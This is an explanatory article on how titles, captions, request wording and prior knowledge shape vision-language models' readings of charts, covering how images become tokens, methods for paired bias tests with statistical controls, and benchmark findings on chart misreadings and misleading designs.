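# How accompanying text changes the way vision-language models read charts

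## What does a vision-language model take in when it is shown a chart?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. The current versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen are examples. People use them to read a figure off a graph, check a trend, or turn a page of graphics into a paragraph of prose. A chart usually comes with a title and often a caption, it may sit inside a long report, and the user's request adds more text. All of this is accompanying text, and it can change how the model describes the chart even when the plotted data stay the same.

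An invented chart will serve as an example. Its three bars show youth unemployment in an unnamed country at 12% in 2010, 9% in 2016 and 10% in 2020. The title above the bars is "Youth unemployment rate, 2010–2020".

### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image must also be converted into vectors. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the usual process. Software resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network that has already learned some associations between pictures and words, turns the patches into vectors. An adapter then converts those vectors to the format that the language model accepts. In the most common design, early fusion, the language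 model processes the converted vectors and the question's tokens together as one sequence. Its attention mechanism calculates how much each item in the sequence should draw on every other item, so the model can link "2016" in a question to the patches around the middle bar.

Other models, such as LLaMA-3.2, instead use deep fusion, which keeps the image vectors outside the sequence. The language model's layers access them through separate attention connections.

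Singh, He and Linzen note in *A Failure of Imagination* (2026) that the language model in Qwen2.5-VL treats image vectors just as it treats word vectors. This design does not mark a chart's bars as evidence or its caption as comment, so if a model distinguishes between them, it does so because of its training.

Vision-language models compress images considerably as they take them in. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). Its successor Qwen3-VL accepts images of varying sizes and merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

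Commercial models differ in the same respects. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 uses about 1,120 tokens per image by default, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. If the axis of the unemployment chart runs from 0 to 15% over a height of 420 pixels, the one-point difference between 2016 and 2020 is 28 pixels, the height of one Claude patch. The model could read the value far more easily from a "9%" label on the bar.

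The processing after the tokens enter the language model is harder to observe. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) traced it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The charts were plain vertical bar charts with meaningless names, and every question asked for the exact value of a named series at a named category. Both models answered about 97% of the 5,932 questions correctly. The researchers then took pairs of charts that differed in one detail and copied internal vectors from one run into the other to find which vectors changed the answer. When a bar's height differed by one axis tick, vectors from around the bar's top restored 78% of the original preference in Qwen and 94% in InternVL. Vectors from the unchanged body of the bar restored only 33% and 49%, so the models were getting the value largely from the top of the bar, where the chart shows it.

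The results for the legend were different. In the early layers of the language model, the vectors that could restore the answer were at the legend's position in the image. By the middle layers, the vectors at the words naming the series in the request could also restore it, and resetting them weakened the effect of an earlier repair to the legend. So part of the chart reading happens at the words of the question. The experiment used meaningless names and neutral wording, so it is no evidence of slant, and it covered only questions that both models got right. Still, the result makes it less surprising that the wording of a request could matter.

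Information can also be lost between the encoder and the language model. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on simple scatter plots. They trained small classifiers on the encoder's vectors and could recover a point's correct coordinates even when the model had given wrong ones. When a plotted value is lost this way, the model usually answers from the printed words and whatever it learned in training.

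### Words that arrive as pixels and words that arrive as text

The title of the unemployment chart is part of the image. It is divided into patches and encoded along with the bars, and the model has to recognise its letters before the words can have any effect. The user's request and any caption pasted below the image bypass the image encoder and reach the model as ordinary text tokens.

Models read printed words well. Particular attention heads, small units of the attention mechanism, do much of this reading, and *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that in four models the same heads can also put into words parts of an image that contain no text. Models also have little trouble matching a label to its mark. Qwen3.5-27B answered 97.46% of such questions correctly in a multiple-choice test that Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) built for *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*.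 *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) argues that models get much of what they know about a chart from its printed text and less from the drawn shapes, the reverse of how people read charts. Some chart benchmarks reward this reliance on text.

Still, the same words can affect a model differently as typed text and as an image. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions, once as typed text and once as a picture of the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 80.3% with the pictures, while GPT-5.2's fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. (Both companies have since released stronger models.) In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in seven models and over 4,000 errors. When models received text as an image, they wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the step-by-step working. The choice of font alone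 could shift accuracy by up to 47 points. On pages from real scientific papers, however, the gap mostly reversed, and GPT-5.2 scored 77% with page images and 52% with the extracted text.

These tests rendered whole questions and documents, so they bear only indirectly on chart titles. They still suggest that experimenters should be cautious when moving a sentence from the title to the caption, because the move changes the sentence's form as well as its place, and either change could cause a difference in the answers.

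When a user uploads a PDF, Claude receives each page as both an image and extracted text, according to Anthropic's *PDF support* guide. Google also adds a PDF's "native text" to the image tokens at its low, medium and high settings. A chart title in a PDF can therefore reach the model twice. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models receive no image metadata, so the models don't see an ordinary image's file name, and naming a chart "jobs_disaster.png" should not change how they read it.

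### Four routes

Words or knowledge from outside the plotted data can act on a reading by four routes:

1. Text in the image, such as the title, the axis labels and any annotation.
2. Text beside the image, such as a caption or the report around it.
3. The wording of the request. "Summarise this chart" and "Explain why youth unemployment is out of control" come with the same three bars.
4. Prior knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can recall without looking at the chart.

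Text beside the image can answer some questions completely and others not at all. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) gives two examples about a table on alcohol advertising. A one-sentence caption is enough to tell which categories the table compares, but the value 12.98 appears only in the image. A correct answer to the question about categories therefore doesn't prove that the model used the image.

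Prior knowledge is the hardest route to observe because it isn't in the prompt. Qwen3-VL's training data included image–caption pairs, web documents that mix pictures with prose, and a large collection about real-world entities, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. If the unemployment chart named a real country, a model with such training might recall published figures for it. Even if the chart named no country, the year 2020 is enough to make the model mention the pandemic.

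### Four levels of description

Some sentences about a chart leave more room for these influences than others. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, asked 120 people to describe charts from a set of 50 and sorted their 2,147 sentences into four levels. Level 1 covers how the chart is built, including its type, title, axes and colours. Level 2 covers statistics, such as the highest value or the difference between two points. Level 3 covers trends and patterns in everyday language ("prices seem to fluctuate but nevertheless increase" is one of their examples). Level 4 adds context and explanation, such as a financial crisis causing a drop in share prices.

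A program with the chart's specification and data could write the sentences at levels 1 and 2, but those at levels 3 and 4 depend on who is looking. The data contain no threshold for calling a drop "sharp" or an exception "notable", and an explanation needs facts that the chart does not contain. Levels 3 and 4 made up 42.9% and 12.9% of the sentences, though these shares do not show how people write unprompted, because the researchers supplied the level 1 sentences themselves. Framing can influence these two levels the most, but it can also affect level 2, since someone has to choose which two points to compare.

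In *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) left level 4 out of their chart captions and told the caption writers not to draw on background knowledge. This keeps out unsupported claims about causes, but also omits what many readers want to know. They also cite earlier experiments in which readers took the prominent feature that a caption stressed, such as a peak, as the chart's main message. Blind readers often have no access to the data except through the description.

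### Which differences count as bias

Accompanying text often helps a model read a chart correctly. Without a label, "12" could mean 12 percent or 12 thousand. A note that the youth unemployment rate counts only young people who are working or looking for work makes it clearer that the rate can fall because unemployed people stop looking, not only because they find jobs. And if a caption mentioned that the statistics office changed its definition in 2018, a summary should hedge the comparison between 2016 and 2020.

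Bias in chart reading is therefore a difference between readings that neither the data nor legitimate context justifies. Legitimate context is text that helps explain what the data mean, such as units, definitions, scope, or a note about a break in the series. A model that misreads the 2016 bar as 8% under every title is making a serious error, but it isn't biased in this sense because its reading doesn't change.

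The unemployment chart could instead be titled "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010" or "Youth unemployment has risen since 2016". Both titles are true, but each is slanted because it stresses one comparison over another that the data support equally. Neither adds a unit, a definition or any new fact about the three values. A model's summaries of the chart under the two titles can differ in some places and not in others.

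| Sentence in the summary | Level | May it change with the title? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bar chart, titled '…', gives the rate for three years." | 1 | Only in the quoted title |
| "The rate was 12% in 2010, 9% in 2016 and 10% in 2020." | 2 | No |
| "The rate was two points lower in 2020 than in 2010, and one point higher than in 2016." | 2 | The order of the comparisons may change |
| "The rate fell and then rose part of the way back." | 3 | No; "steady improvement" and "a worsening trend" both misdescribe the bars |
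| "The pandemic pushed the rate up in 2020." | 4 | No; neither title offers evidence of a cause |

Omission is a difficult case because two summaries can be accurate in every sentence and still lead readers to opposite conclusions, if one mentions only the fall and the other only the rise. The pair is biased by the definition above, since the data did not change and the titles added no information to them. Arguably, a title is part of the chart, and a faithful summary should convey the point the chart's author wanted to make. The summary can attribute that point to the title ("the title stresses the fall since 2010") and still give the other comparison.

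A request differs from a title because the person asking is entitled to narrow the subject. If they ask "How has the rate changed since 2016?", "It rose by one point" is a complete answer. "Why is youth unemployment out of control?" adds a premise instead of narrowing the subject. Three bars at 12, 9 and 10% cannot support that premise, and a sound answer would have to point that out before offering any reasons.

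## How can a test show that the text changed the reading?

Suppose a model is given the unemployment chart under the title "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010" and writes that the job market for young people is improving. The summary agrees with the title, but the model might have written the same thing under the title "Youth unemployment rate, 2010–2020". A tester can check this with a paired test. The tester gives the model the same chart and request twice, changing only one piece of the accompanying text, and compares the two answers. Repeating this over many charts shows how often the answers change and in which direction.

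### Why accuracy is not enough

Chart benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A low score doesn't show that the title misled the model, because misreadings that occur under every title also lower accuracy. Comparing accuracy under two titles is better, but it shows only the net change. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under a neutral title and 60 under a slanted one, it may have given identical answers, or the slanted title may have corrected ten answers and caused ten new errors.

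Accuracy can also rise because the text contains the answer. *The Plot Thickens* (Valentim and Dhanoa, 2025) tested models on charts with neutral and suggestive titles. One of the suggestive titles was "Samsung Leads, Apple Second in Global Phone Market Share", and a model can name the market leader from that title without reading the chart. Measuring accuracy may not reveal a title's effect on free-text summaries at all, because a one-sided summary can be accurate.

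### Scoring a pair of answers

For questions with short answers, the simplest score is the share of answers that switch when the text changes, which researchers often call the flip rate. It doesn't show whether answers moved towards the text or away from it, so a tester should also record the direction of each switch. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a chart that supported one answer and a written report that supported another. They counted an answer towards a source only if it matched that source and not the other, and reported the rest separately, so unusable answers did not count as a move towards either source.

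The flip rate also misses shifts that are too small to change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did. But swapping male words for female ones lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to lower a 50% probability to about 38%. Both this measure and Ghosh and colleagues' log-likelihood margin require the model's token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models.

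Free-text summaries almost never match word for word, so counting switches does not work for them. One alternative is a sentence-embedding model, which turns each summary into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the product $u \cdot v$ is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

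In *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this distance to compare answers about the same chart when only the social group named in the request changed. They masked the group names first, because the names alone would have increased the distance. They also read 200 pairs of answers to decide how large a distance mattered, and found that pairs with a distance above 0.10 typically differed in substance, tone or framing.

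Cosine distance can miss a change of tone in near-identical wording. "The rate rose slightly to 10% in 2020" and "The rate rose worryingly to 10% in 2020" differ by one word, so their distance may well be small, but only the second expresses a judgement. Rahman and colleagues found that some pairs still differed in tone or implied severity after a correction method had reduced the distances. Distance also has no direction, so a value of 0.15 does not show which group got the gloomier account.

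A second language model, called a judge model, can rate the tone of each summary directly, for instance from 1 (things are getting worse) to 5 (things are getting better). Comparing the scores shows which way the tone shifted, but a slanted title may influence the judge as well as the model under test. It is safer to show the judge each summary without the title, and to have people rate a sample as a check.

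### The same input twice

These scores mean little until the tester knows how much the answers vary when the input stays the same. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

Repeated runs of a model on the same input often give different results. Processors round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on which other requests the processor is handling at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in four open models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Variation is therefore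 greatest on charts where the model is uncertain, which are presumably also the charts where a caption could most easily change the answer.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Many of those texts may have given the same answer in different words, but *M-GATE* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy also varied by a few points between repeated runs. The variation was largest for reasoning models, where an early difference carries through a long chain of working. Some of those models don't accept temperature 0.

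Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna's results varied between two runs of the same test. They gave it 300 arithmetic items, each pairing a picture of one word problem with the text of another, and ran the undamaged versions twice. The model followed the text in 65.9% of usable answers in one run and 60.2% in the other. If someone had changed a caption between the runs, they could easily have mistaken the 5.7-point gap for the caption's effect. The main result, how much more strongly the model reacted to damaged text than to damaged images, also depended on which run served as the baseline. The estimate was 0.32 with one run and 0.20 with the other, though both showed a stronger reaction to damaged text.

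A paired test therefore needs a repeat control, in which the tester gives the identical input at least twice and scores those answers the same way as the real pairs. Rahman and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0.2, where two answers to the same prompt can differ, but they report no such repeat. Keeping the chart and prompt template fixed thus doesn't establish their claim that any difference between two answers must come from the group term. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain everything they found, since Claude 4 Sonnet's average distance was 0.02 when the race changed and 0.25 when the religion did. But readers can't tell how much of, say, GPT-4o's 0.15 for race was noise.

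### A harmless rewording as a second control

Even with a repeat control, a model may switch its answer because of the text's wording rather than its message. "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010" differs from the neutral title in slant, but also in length and grammar, and models can be sensitive to any rewording. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence instead. The changes after the gender swap may therefore reflect sensitivity to rewording rather than gender bias.

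They then tested several kinds of edit on two Llama models, which gave 24 comparisons. In 14 of these the effect was larger than run-to-run variation, but 12 of the 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The two checks used different statistics, so the paraphrase control may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. They still detected a strong effect when the question was simply "Is this patient male?", where the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

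The control has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. On one of the medical questions, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. For the unemployment chart, a tester could use a reworded neutral title of about the right length, such as "The rate of unemployment among young people from 2010 to 2020". If the model changes its answer as often between the two neutral titles as between a neutral and a slanted one, the test has found no special effect of the slant. The slant may still have an effect, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning a little and so inflate the flip rate used as the baseline.

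### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks one question about each of 100 charts, and each question has two possible answers, one of which a new caption favours. The model answers every question three times, twice with the original caption and once with the new one. Between the two runs with the original caption, 11 answers switch. Between the first run and the run with the new caption, 18 switch, which is 7 percentage points more.

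An excess of 7 points on 100 charts is not much. If the two counts came from separate sets of charts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{100} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 points. Using the same charts for both counts helps. Say that 6 charts switched in both comparisons, 12 only with the new caption and 5 only in the repeat. The standard error then falls to about 4 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from roughly −1 to 15. Chance could still explain it.

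The direction of the switches is more informative. Of the 18, 14 move towards the answer that the caption favours and 4 move away. If the caption had no effect, the two runs would be interchangeable, and a switch would be as likely to go one way as the other. A sign test gives the probability that 18 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{18}{14}+\binom{18}{15}+\binom{18}{16}+\binom{18}{17}+\binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = 2 \times \frac{4048}{262144} \approx 0.03$$

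This is moderate evidence that the caption moved answers toward its claim, and the share of answers agreeing with the caption rose by 10 points. Rewording alone is an unlikely explanation, because there is no obvious reason it would shift answers in that direction. The tester should choose the sign test before seeing the data, because trying several tests and reporting the best one makes it easy to get a p-value of 0.03 by chance.

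More repeats would help up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test. Averaging over repeats reduces only prediction noise, so reducing data noise takes more charts. In Wang's example of comparing two models on 164 coding questions, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, but only 2 to 4 points with both. Valentim and Dhanoa put each question to their models 20 times, which lets a tester compare rates, such as 9 out of 20 and 14 out of 20, instead of single answers.

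### Showing that the text made no difference

Some models do read the chart the same way regardless of the text, and a test should be able to show this as well. Finding no significant effect is not enough, because a test with ten charts would rarely detect one even if it existed. An equivalence test can provide the missing evidence. The tester sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in the positive direction, and the other does the same for the negative direction. If both hypotheses are rejected, the tester can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. With a 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

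The worked example could not have shown that the excess was within a margin of 5 points. With a standard error of 4 points, even a measured excess of exactly zero would have given an interval of about −7 to 7.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether the average cosine distance lay between 0 and 0.10. An average distance can hardly fall below zero, so only the upper limit matters in practice. Testing the average can also hide a lot of variation. Qwen3-VL-32B passed for age with an average of 0.09, although about a third of its pairs were above 0.10. The 0.10 margin is specific to the embedding model they used, so a study that uses a different embedding model can't simply adopt it.

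### Prompts and charts that distort the result

A careful statistical test cannot correct for a prompt that changes how the model behaves. In their chart test, Ghosh and colleagues told the models that they would receive "two conflicting evidence sources". Someone who pastes a report into a chatbot gives no such warning, so a model might compare the sources in the test but not in ordinary use. In their prompt for chart summaries, Rahman and colleagues demanded a "strong opinion" and a "polarized perspective". Those instructions can turn a lean that would barely show in a plain summary into a verdict, so the measured distances may overstate how far ordinary summaries diverge.

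Forcing a model to pick an answer when a chart and caption disagree also causes problems, because the test records a preference even where the best reply would be that the sources conflict. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test abstention. Valentim and Dhanoa included an "omit" option and counted how often the models used it. Rahman and colleagues state that models could abstain when asked which group a chart described, but the prompt template in their paper lists only options A and B. This makes their very low abstention rates hard to interpret.

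Another drawback of published charts is that the model may have seen them in training. If it remembers the values, it can give the same correct answer under every caption, and a paired test would count this as faithful reading. Valentim and Dhanoa report that Hong and colleagues dealt with this by removing the real-world references from a standard test of chart reading. Invented data serve the same purpose but lack the context that real charts have.

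When a test changes the name of a social group in a template sentence, the sentence can sound normal for one group and odd for another. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, retitled *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* in a 2026 version. They changed the race in sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Many of the models, which were mostly small and are now old, wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentence said "White" than on average across groups.

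The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility. They suspect that the models were reacting to unusual wording, since English texts often leave whiteness unstated, but they did not test that explanation directly. The same could happen with a request that introduces a chart as "about citizens", since most reports on unemployment would not say so. The tester can compare requests that name a group with a version that names none.

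## What do models get wrong about charts when the text is honest?

Vision-language models misread charts even when no title or caption pushes them towards an answer, and how often depends heavily on the test. On ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions, scores have barely changed since 2024. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) lists 90.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 89.6% for GPT-5 (2025).

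CharXiv is a harder test than ChartQA. Its charts come from scientific papers, and its reasoning questions need several steps. In May 2026, Dong, He and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-A22B, a large open model, on 1,000 of these questions in *Hierarchical Visual Agent*. The model got 62.1% right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 90.2% on ChartQA. It got 78.9% right when it had to read off a single value, but only 54.4% when it had to compare two items and 52.5% when it had to count the items that met a condition. The researchers' own system, which zooms in on parts of the chart and runs code on them, raised overall accuracy only to 64.2%.

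*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 questions, written by hand, about charts from 184 websites. In May 2025 the best of 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, while people answered 93% of a sample correctly. On questions that mainly required looking at the shapes in a chart, Gemini got 53.3% right and people got 56 out of 57 right.

The laboratories have released stronger models since then, so the scores in this section are a better guide to which chart features cause errors than to how often the best models of December 2026 fail.

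### When the printed words are enough

A model can do well on ChartQA without judging the height of any bar. Tang and colleagues showed this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before seeing the question, the model wrote down all the text in each chart, including the title, the caption and any printed values, and was told not to estimate values that weren't printed. It then answered the question from that text alone and got 74.1% right, compared with 87.4% when it had the image. On ChartMuseum, it got 15.2% right from the text alone and 61.3% with the image.

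The difference comes from the charts. Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChartQAPro* that ChartQA consists mainly of bar, line and pie charts with the numbers printed on the marks. Reading the printed numbers is the right way to read these charts, but it makes a high ChartQA score weak evidence that a model could read the same charts without them.

Models can answer some chart questions without seeing the chart. In September 2026, Zhong and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test without the images. On questions about an element's role in a chart, such as whether it belongs to the data or to the axes and grid, seven models still scored between 78% and 92%, compared with 25% for guessing. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 92.4% without the image and 93.4% with it. The prompt defined the possible roles, which probably made many answers easy to infer from the question.

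Qwen3.5-27B scored 97.46% on matching labels to marks, but in this control, without the image, it still got 71.75% of those questions right. Guessing would give about 29%. The image added about 26 points, and the model could apparently work out much of the rest from the question and its answer options. Anyone testing the effect of captions should avoid such questions, as well as charts that the model remembers, because an answer that stays the same when the caption changes doesn't show that the model relied on the chart.

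### Values without a printed number

Masry and colleagues built ChartQAPro to be harder than ChartQA, with 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, dashboards and infographics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.5% on ChartQA to 55.8% on ChartQAPro, where people scored 85.0%. In the 150 samples the researchers examined, open models often failed to follow the instructions or made arithmetic mistakes. The commercial models mostly misread values, especially when a chart was crowded or when they had to infer a value from the height or area of a mark.

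Charts that show values as areas seem to be particularly hard for models. Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, which averaged 7.4% on these charts. People averaged 91.5% on charts of this kind in an earlier study. The models' average comes from only five charts, but the choice of charts is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some errors happen because models convert charts into numbers when they don't need to. Suppose the unemployment chart has no printed values and a user asks whether the rate was higher in 2016 or in 2020. A person would check which bar is taller, but a model may estimate the values as 9.8% and 9.6% and give the wrong year. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in 50 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Fourteen of them involved misidentifying a position or value on an axis, and in three of those the question only asked for a comparison of sizes. Claude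 3.7 Sonnet chose an unsuitable method more often, in 16% of its sampled errors. For instance, it tried to extract exact values that even a person couldn't read from the chart.

Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem in 2025. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ChartMuseum score from 60.3% to 61.7%. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-A22B more, raising its CharXiv score from 45.7% to 62.1%, but most of that gain came from tasks that require combining values, such as comparing, counting and finding extremes. Its accuracy on reading a single value rose by only 3.5 points.

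### Crowded charts

Dong and colleagues isolated the effect of crowding by placing the chart needed to answer a question among irrelevant charts. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-A22B answered 88.5% of questions correctly when the image contained one chart and 83.1% when it contained six. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 5.4 points to 2.6.

A drop of five points is modest, and these were simple questions. Crowding within a single plot lowers accuracy more. Tang and colleagues overlaid several histograms, with no text, and asked which ones had a long tail to the left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms rose from four to nine, while people's accuracy hardly changed.

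Models also seem nearly unable to tell which of two overlapping marks is in front. When Zhong and colleagues tested this, seven models scored between 50.0% and 64.6%, and guessing would give 50%. InternVL3-8B did better without the image (67.7%) than with it (56.3%), though that difference may be chance, since the test had only 96 questions and each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Even so, the image evidently gave the models little help.

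### Which line is which?

A model can read a value correctly but attach it to the wrong name. In a summary, this is worse than a small misreading because it can reverse a statement about, for example, which country did better.

On real charts, matching marks to a legend's colour or pattern is a common source of error. Among sampled ChartMuseum questions that needed more than text, about 20% required it. It accounted for 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sampled errors and 28% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The 97% that Qwen3.5-27B reached for Zhong and colleagues may not contradict this, because the model is newer, their charts came from a program with 14 templates, and the answer options alone gave strong clues to the answers. ChartMuseum's charts include infographics and unconventional designs, where the colours may be similar and the legend far from the marks.

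Crossing lines cause another version of the same mistake. Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026), in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, asked models to turn charts back into tables and scored each table twice, once requiring every value to be under the right name and once ignoring the names. The gap between the two scores shows how many correct values were under the wrong name. For GPT-4o, the gap grew from 3.8 points on charts with one or two data series to 9.6 points on charts with five or six. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap stayed near one point or below, but its accuracy still fell from 87.6 to 66.7, so it must have been misreading the values themselves.

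### The numbers on the axis

The main purpose of that study was to find out how much the y-axis matters. Song and colleagues drew the same data with different axes and compared the tables that the models produced. A reading loses credit in proportion to its error:

$$D = \min\left(1, \frac{|g-p|}{t}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the true value, $p$ is the model's reading, and $t$ is one fifth of the gap between neighbouring labelled ticks. If the unemployment chart has a labelled tick every 3 points, $t$ is 0.6, so a reading of 9.3% for 2016 loses half the credit and a reading of 10% loses all of it. A perfect table scores 100.

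The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six models the researchers tested in September 2025. For the right-hand column, the prompt also included the tick values as typed text.

| Y-axis | Image only | Image and typed tick values |
|---|---|---|
| Six ticks, plain numbers, starting at zero | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Eleven ticks | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Three ticks | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| Highest tick doubled, so the data sit low in the chart | 44.3 | 49.9 |
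| Lowest tick below zero | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| Abbreviated numbers, such as 7K | 46.5 | 61.3 |

None of these axes is misleading, and newspapers use all of them. Yet removing three of the six ticks halved the score. The score fell even though the scoring was more lenient for charts with three ticks, where the wider gap between ticks makes $t$ larger and so allows larger errors.

The drop in scores with abbreviated numbers is harder to interpret. A model that writes 7 for a bar at 7K has read the height correctly but dropped the unit, and it scores zero, the same as a model that misread the height. Either error would badly mislead a reader of the table.

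GPT-4o scored only 8.8 on the plainest axis. On charts with values of the same size as the unemployment rates, its average error was about 3.5 times $t$. In the unemployment chart, that would be about two percentage points, twice the difference between 2016 and 2020, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's error would be about 0.2 points. Models that people used in the same year therefore differ widely in how far they can rely on the bars.

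### When the question comes with a paragraph

Some ChartQAPro questions come with a paragraph about the chart, and commercial models did better on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.3% with a paragraph and 54.3% without one, and GPT-4o scored 52.3% and 40.0%. The paragraph may have helped the models read the chart, but these scores alone don't show that it did.

Comparing scores on questions with and without a paragraph can't show what the paragraph does, because the two scores come from different questions about different charts. Some of the questions with a paragraph refer only to the text, so a model could answer them without reading the chart. Only a paired test, with the same questions about the same charts, could measure the paragraph's effect. The scores do show that extra text doesn't help some small models. TinyChart, a model built for charts, scored 15.3% on questions without a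 paragraph and 0.4% on questions with one.

### Designs that mislead

A misleading design presents correct data in a way that is easy to misread. If the axis of the unemployment chart started at 8% instead of zero, the bar for 2010 would be four times as tall as the bar for 2016, although the rate was only a third higher. The text can still be entirely honest, since the tick labels are correct and a careful reader can work out the true values from them.

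*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) tests how often misleading charts deceive models. Its benchmark, VisDeception, contains 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight kinds of misleading design. Both charts in a pair show the same data and differ only in the one design choice that makes one of them misleading. The models got the same question about each chart, with seven ordered answer options, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". The prompts did not hint that anything might be wrong with the chart.

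The researchers' Deception Score measures how much further from the right answer a model lands when it sees the misleading chart:

$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\Big)$$

For each pair $i$, $G_i$ is the number of the right answer, and $O_i$ and $M_i$ are the model's answers for the faithful and misleading charts. If the right answer is 3 and the model chooses 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. The score can range from −6 to 6, and a model that makes the same errors on both charts gets 0.

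In one pair of charts, the data rises moderately, so the correct answer is 6. The misleading version puts the high values at the bottom of the axis, which makes the line slope downwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2, "moderate decrease", mistaking the direction of the line for the direction of the data.

For Gemini this was an exception. The table gives the scores of four of the ten models by design.

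| Misleading design | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Chart type that doesn't suit the data | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Bubbles out of proportion to the values | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
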